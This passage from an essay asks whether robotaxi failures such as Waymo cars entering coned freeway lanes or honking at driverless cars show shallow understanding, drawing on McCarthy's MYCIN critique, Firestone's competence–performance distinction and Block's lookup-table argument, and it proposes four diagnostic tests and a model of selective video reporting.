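Keijzer was most interested in why people kept retelling the story despite the evidence against it. One of his explanations is that people automatically sort what they see into agents and mere things, and are fascinated by a creature that seems to switch from one to the other. Stories about driverless cars may spread for the same reason. People have also kept repeating the myths about the salt ring and the missed flight in Scottsdale after they were corrected.

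### Rules without common sense

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, made a version of the argument that doesn't depend on insects. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), he called expert systems, which are programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules, "brittle". He meant that they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had planned for and usually didn't recognise their own limitations.

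His main example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. It held information about bacteria, symptoms and drugs, but had no concept of death. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would probably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of diarrhoea long before then.

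Yet in its own field MYCIN scored better than medical students and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists. The same program can therefore make foolish errors and get better-than-average results. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes is good evidence that its cars are safe, but it can't show that they understand what they are doing.

McCarthy also explained how a program can contain a fact without being able to use it freely. A person who knows that colliding objects make a noise can use this to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to work out why a dog barked. McCarthy argued that an expert system's rule contains such a fact only as part of one procedure. The honking Waymos are an example. When another car backed up too close, their software could use the fact that a horn warns drivers, but it apparently couldn't use that fact to work out that a horn is useless when the other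 car has no driver.

Much of today's driving software learns from recorded driving instead of following a list of rules, so McCarthy's diagnosis may not fully apply to it. A learned model may be able to use one fact in many ways. His point about limitations applies better. Koopman made much the same point 42 years later when he complained that Waymo's cars struggle to recognise a new situation.

McCarthy added that MYCIN worked reasonably well if the doctor had common sense and understood the program's limits. The doctor read every recommendation before acting on it. Remote assistance is a similar safeguard for robotaxis, but a robotaxi usually acts before a person checks its decision, and it may not ask for help at all.

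### What a failure doesn't prove

The argument that driverless cars fail because they meet situations they weren't prepared for starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does. People who know English well still stumble over long sentences because their memory is limited. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers who compare people with machines had neglected this distinction, and *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applied it to language models.

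Firestone's first example is babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Psychologists suspected that the babies just had poor control of their hands, so they had them watch puppet shows instead. The babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised. They had some knowledge of gravity that their ordinary behaviour didn't reveal.

According to Firestone, a fair comparison can give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or give each a task that suits it. One experiment took the second approach. Image-recognition software that had to choose from a fixed list of labels had confidently labelled a meaningless pattern of bars as a crossword puzzle. No person would give that answer unprompted, but when people had to choose between labels from that list, they tended to agree with the software, because "crossword puzzle" was the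 least bad option.

Firestone wrote about recognising images, not driving, but the idea extends to a car's body and permissions. The planner chooses from a limited list of actions, which might include waiting, creeping forward and going round, and the car has no way to lift a cone off its hood. A fair test would give a person only the car's controls, the car's view of the street and the company's rules.

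Remote assistance is close to a daily version of this test. A Waymo employee viewing the car's camera images can suggest only things the car can do. If that person solves the problem in a few seconds by marking a lane as closed, the car's body can't have been the obstacle. The person may still have had an advantage, if the car wasn't allowed to proceed without approval. Waymo could settle much of the argument by publishing how often its staff supply information the car lacked and how often they only approve what it had already proposed.

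A fair assessment also requires a realistic view of human drivers. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. Human drivers follow navigation apps into dead ends, block junctions and sometimes enter lanes that road crews have closed, although they know what cones are for. Attentive drivers rarely do these things, but robotaxis also share the road with tired and distracted drivers.

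Still, a defender of the cars can't blame every failure on unfair conditions. Some researchers thought chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they had the wrong vocal tract, so they raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Removing the obstacle made little difference, which suggested that chimpanzees lacked the ability to learn a language.

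In a similar case from Firestone, nine image-recognition networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Sharper eyesight or a different list of possible answers couldn't explain why people do better. Those networks are old, and newer models may do much better, but the same reasoning applies to Waymo's cars entering closed freeway lanes. A person with the same controls, view and rules would normally have stayed out, so the cars' hardware and rules don't explain the mistake.

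### When the car isn't allowed to act

If a car fails because of shallow understanding or unhandled input, its software lacked something. A car may also register the situation correctly and have a sensible response available, but fail because a rule forbids that response (the not-permitted reading).

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block distinguishes a disposition, which is what a system will do in given circumstances, from a capacity, which is what it could do if nothing inside it got in the way. An intelligent person who is paralysed, or who believes that acting intelligently is against their interests, has the capacity to act intelligently but not the disposition. Similarly, a hard constraint can stop a car's planner from using a good path it has found. To an onlooker, that car looks the same as one that has found no good path.

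Changes in how Waymo's cars drive offer some support for this reading. Bindley describes cars that once had a reputation for extreme caution and now accelerate hard the moment a light turns green. Waymo probably didn't have to teach them anything new about traffic lights, so at least some of their earlier caution probably came from limits the company had set. But Waymo made many other software changes over the same period, and an outsider can't tell whether the cars drive differently because they are allowed to do more or because they are able to.

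The company could test whether a particular rule was the obstacle by replaying a recorded incident in a simulator with that rule removed. The rule was to blame if the planner then took the path a sensible driver would take, but the problem had another cause if the car still waited or drove somewhere absurd.

Even if a car stays put because a rule forbids it to move, the company may have made the rule because it doubts the car's understanding. Employers give taxi drivers some discretion because they trust them to recognise an exception. A robotaxi company may forbid its cars to move with anything on the hood because it doesn't trust the software to distinguish a cone from a person's arm.

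### A machine with every answer stored

Block's main argument in the same paper concerns a machine that chats by typed messages. Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour of typing, so a huge team of programmers could, in principle, list every one in which one side's replies make sense. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types the next line from it. It would answer anything sensibly for an hour, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

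He extends the idea to a robot that acts in the world, since its sensors also produce only a finite number of different readings in a given time. The robot could be a car. Suppose its camera takes ten black-and-white pictures a second, each made of 100 by 100 dots. The number of different minutes it could record is

$$2^{100 \times 100 \times 600} = 2^{6{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{1{,}800{,}000}$$

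The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could build this car, but it is useful to imagine it.

If the programmers forgot one entry, perhaps the one for a cone on the hood, the car would do something foolish when it met that situation. Its makers could say that they hadn't prepared it for the cone, and critics could say that it understood nothing. Both would be right, although the two explanations are often presented as rivals. The car would have failed on that occasion because it had no entry for the cone, and it would have needed one because its understanding was shallow.

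If the missing entry were filled in, the car would never fail again, but it would understand no more than before. A perfect driving record therefore couldn't prove understanding. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes part of Block's reasoning, arguing that the chatting machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if that is right about the chatting machine, the car example still shows that results alone are not enough to judge understanding.

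The computers in real cars are far too small to hold such a table, so software that coped with thousands of situations its designers had never listed would have to use general rules of some kind. That would be real evidence of understanding, though not proof. We can therefore learn more by watching a car in situations that are new to it than by counting the miles it has driven on familiar roads.

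Block also describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His games are brilliant but show nothing about his own ability. Similarly, a robotaxi might get through a construction site because an employee told it which lane was closed. Anyone judging the car's understanding by how well it handled the site would need to know whether it had help.

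### Four tests

Four questions can turn this dispute into something that evidence could settle.

If a person with the car's body and the same rules would also get stuck, the failure isn't evidence about the car's understanding. "The same rules" must mean traffic law and company policy, not every line of the car's program, because otherwise the person would have to do whatever the car did and the comparison would be pointless.

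A car that mistakes a traffic cone for something else may only need better perception, but if it identifies the cone correctly and still behaves foolishly, it either doesn't know what cones are for or has a rule against using that knowledge.

*Did the fix carry over to new variants?* If engineers repair the response to one arrangement of cones and the car then handles arrangements they never tried, the software has gained something general, whereas if every new arrangement needs its own repair, it is closer to Block's table. But a general fix can still be crude. A penalty that grows the longer the car is delayed would free it from many different traps, even if the software had no grasp of what they were.

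*Did the car notice that it was making no progress?* The wasp story was supposed to answer this question. Asking for help should count as noticing, even if the help takes a long time to arrive. A simple timer would pass this test, so passing is weak evidence of understanding, while failing shows that the car lacked even a working timer.

The table applies these questions to five cases. "Unknown" means that the company has not said, or that nobody has run the test.

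| Case | Would a person be stuck too? | Object identified? | Fix carried over? | Lack of progress noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone on the hood | Partly; a person confined to the car couldn't remove the cone but might creep to the kerb | Unknown | Unknown; neither company announced a software fix | Probably; the car stopped and flashed its lights |
| Coned freeway lanes | No | Apparently not always | No; more incidents followed both updates | Does not apply; the car kept moving |
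| Salt ring | Only if the rule against crossing had no exceptions | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Honking | No | The reversing car, yes; the lack of a driver, apparently not | Not at first; Waymo said a later update worked | No sign of it |
| Circling in Scottsdale | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; a support agent received an alert from an undisclosed source |

The freeway lane closures are the strongest evidence of shallow understanding, because a person would have avoided the mistake and two fixes didn't work at later closures. However, Waymo has not said how those later closures differed. The honking did little harm beyond the noise, though it looks almost as bad in the table.

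Eight of the twenty answers are unknown. The biggest gap is whether the car identified the object. Companies have not disclosed this for the hood cone or for Scottsdale, though headlines about a "confused" car tend to assume an answer. Three of the unknowns are for the salt ring, because nobody is known to have tried it on a driverless car. It is still a thought experiment, much like Block's machine.

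### Which failures get filmed

Most of these cases became known because somebody filmed them. A robotaxi circling a roundabout 37 times makes a better video than one that hesitates at a badly parked van and then goes round it, so the public sees a very uneven sample of how the cars handle odd situations.

The size of the distortion is easy to underestimate. Let f be the share of odd situations that the cars mishandle, a the chance that somebody posts a video of a failure, and b the chance that somebody posts a video of a success. The share of videos that show a failure is

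$$\frac{f a}{f a + (1-f)\, b}$$

As an invented example, suppose that the cars mishandle 1% of odd situations, and that people post half of the failures but only one in 10,000 successes. Then 98% of the videos would show failures. If the cars failed a tenth as often, 83% of the videos would still show failures. If the fleet also met ten times as many odd situations over the same period, the number of failure videos would stay the same. Someone who judged the cars only by videos would hardly notice the improvement.

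Crash reports are less selective, because US companies must report driverless-car crashes even if nobody finds them interesting. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines such crashes one by one, and many are hard to judge. In Phoenix, a Waymo braked and changed lanes after a dog ran into the road, and another vehicle hit it from behind. The Waymo may have braked suddenly and surprised the other driver, or it may have done what most people would do. Near a school in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo hit a child after braking from 17 mph to 6 mph. Waymo says a human driver would not have slowed as quickly, but it is unclear whether the car should have been going more slowly at drop-off time.

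Selection doesn't explain every complaint. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that compared Waymo's crash figures with other problems, including disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Fire departments log robotaxis that get in their way as part of their job, not because the incidents are entertaining. But these records list only failures, so they don't show how many fire engines the cars let past.

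Selection also hides some of the cars' failures. Nobody outside the company sees a loop that a remote employee ends on the first lap, or a car that gets stuck in a depot with no livestream. A researcher would need a random sample of odd situations from the companies' logs, including the ones that ended well, to estimate how often the cars fail in new situations. No company is known to have released such a sample.

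### Does driving need general intelligence?

Robotaxis have driven hundreds of millions of miles with no human driver, which shows that most driving doesn't require anything like general intelligence. Critics of the cars often argue that it's needed because almost anything can happen on a road. The disagreement is now about the rare situations, and who or what should deal with them.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, warns against reading too much into good results. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* sums up a point he has made for years. When a person does one difficult thing well, we can reasonably expect them to manage many others, but we can't infer the same about a machine. Someone who had driven safely for 20 years would almost certainly know what to do inside a ring of salt, while a car's safe record gives much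 less reason to expect that. Firestone and Brooks warn against opposite mistakes, so one can consistently agree with both.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that learned software performs badly on anything far from its training data. In 2022 he cited a Tesla that had failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of a road. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former adviser to NHTSA, wrote in 2023 that the software in driverless cars could not understand a situation or its context as a person would. Both arguments predate much of the software now on the road, so they are better read as predictions than as descriptions of current cars. The freeway closures fit these predictions, but the growth in driverless miles shows that a company can expand a long way before these limits stop it.

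Koopman's criticism is more specific. He wants a car to recognise when it can't handle a situation and ask for help, which takes less intelligence than solving the problem. A car that did this reliably could be safe even if it understood little, provided enough people were available to answer.

*Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) reports that Waymo calls its unexpected situations "edge cases". The New York Times article that The Star reprinted similarly describes cars meeting situations "they have no script to handle". This language fits the unhandled-input reading, since a company can write a missing script. But it can also make a failure sound less predictable than it was. On July 4, 2026, as more than 100,000 people left a fireworks show on San Francisco's waterfront, Waymos blocked junctions and held up some of the people behind them for more than three hours. At least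 two drove over exploding fireworks. A car driving over a lit firework may be a rare event, but a huge crowd going home after an Independence Day show is predictable, since the holiday falls on the same date every year.

Writing scripts one at a time gets slower as a fleet grows. Suppose that the second most common kind of odd situation is a quarter as frequent as the most common, the third a ninth as frequent, and so on. After engineers have dealt with the n most common kinds, the share of odd situations that the cars still can't handle is

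$$\frac{\sum_{k>n} 1/k^2}{\sum_{k \ge 1} 1/k^2} \approx \frac{0.6}{n}$$

With 100 kinds fixed, that is about 0.6%, and with 1,000 it is 0.06%. If the fleet drives ten times as far in the meantime, the cars will fail as often each week as they did before. This could explain why the public keeps hearing about new unusual incidents while Waymo says they are becoming rarer per mile. A repair that covers hundreds of kinds at once would help far more, which is the practical argument for giving a car some general understanding.

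Waymo seems to accept part of this argument. In December 2025 it said its driving software includes a vision-language model, based on Google's Gemini, to help with rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. A model trained on a large share of what people have written and photographed may well have learned why drivers avoid fires, even if no Waymo car has ever encountered one. The model could also make the cars easier to mislead with planted signs, which have misled such models in tests.

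Narrower engineering can still achieve a great deal. Unusual static obstacles account for a falling share of Motional's requests for remote help, which the company credited to better manoeuvres rather than a broader understanding of the world. People handle the remaining problems over a wireless connection, so the general intelligence that robotaxi companies already use is mostly human.
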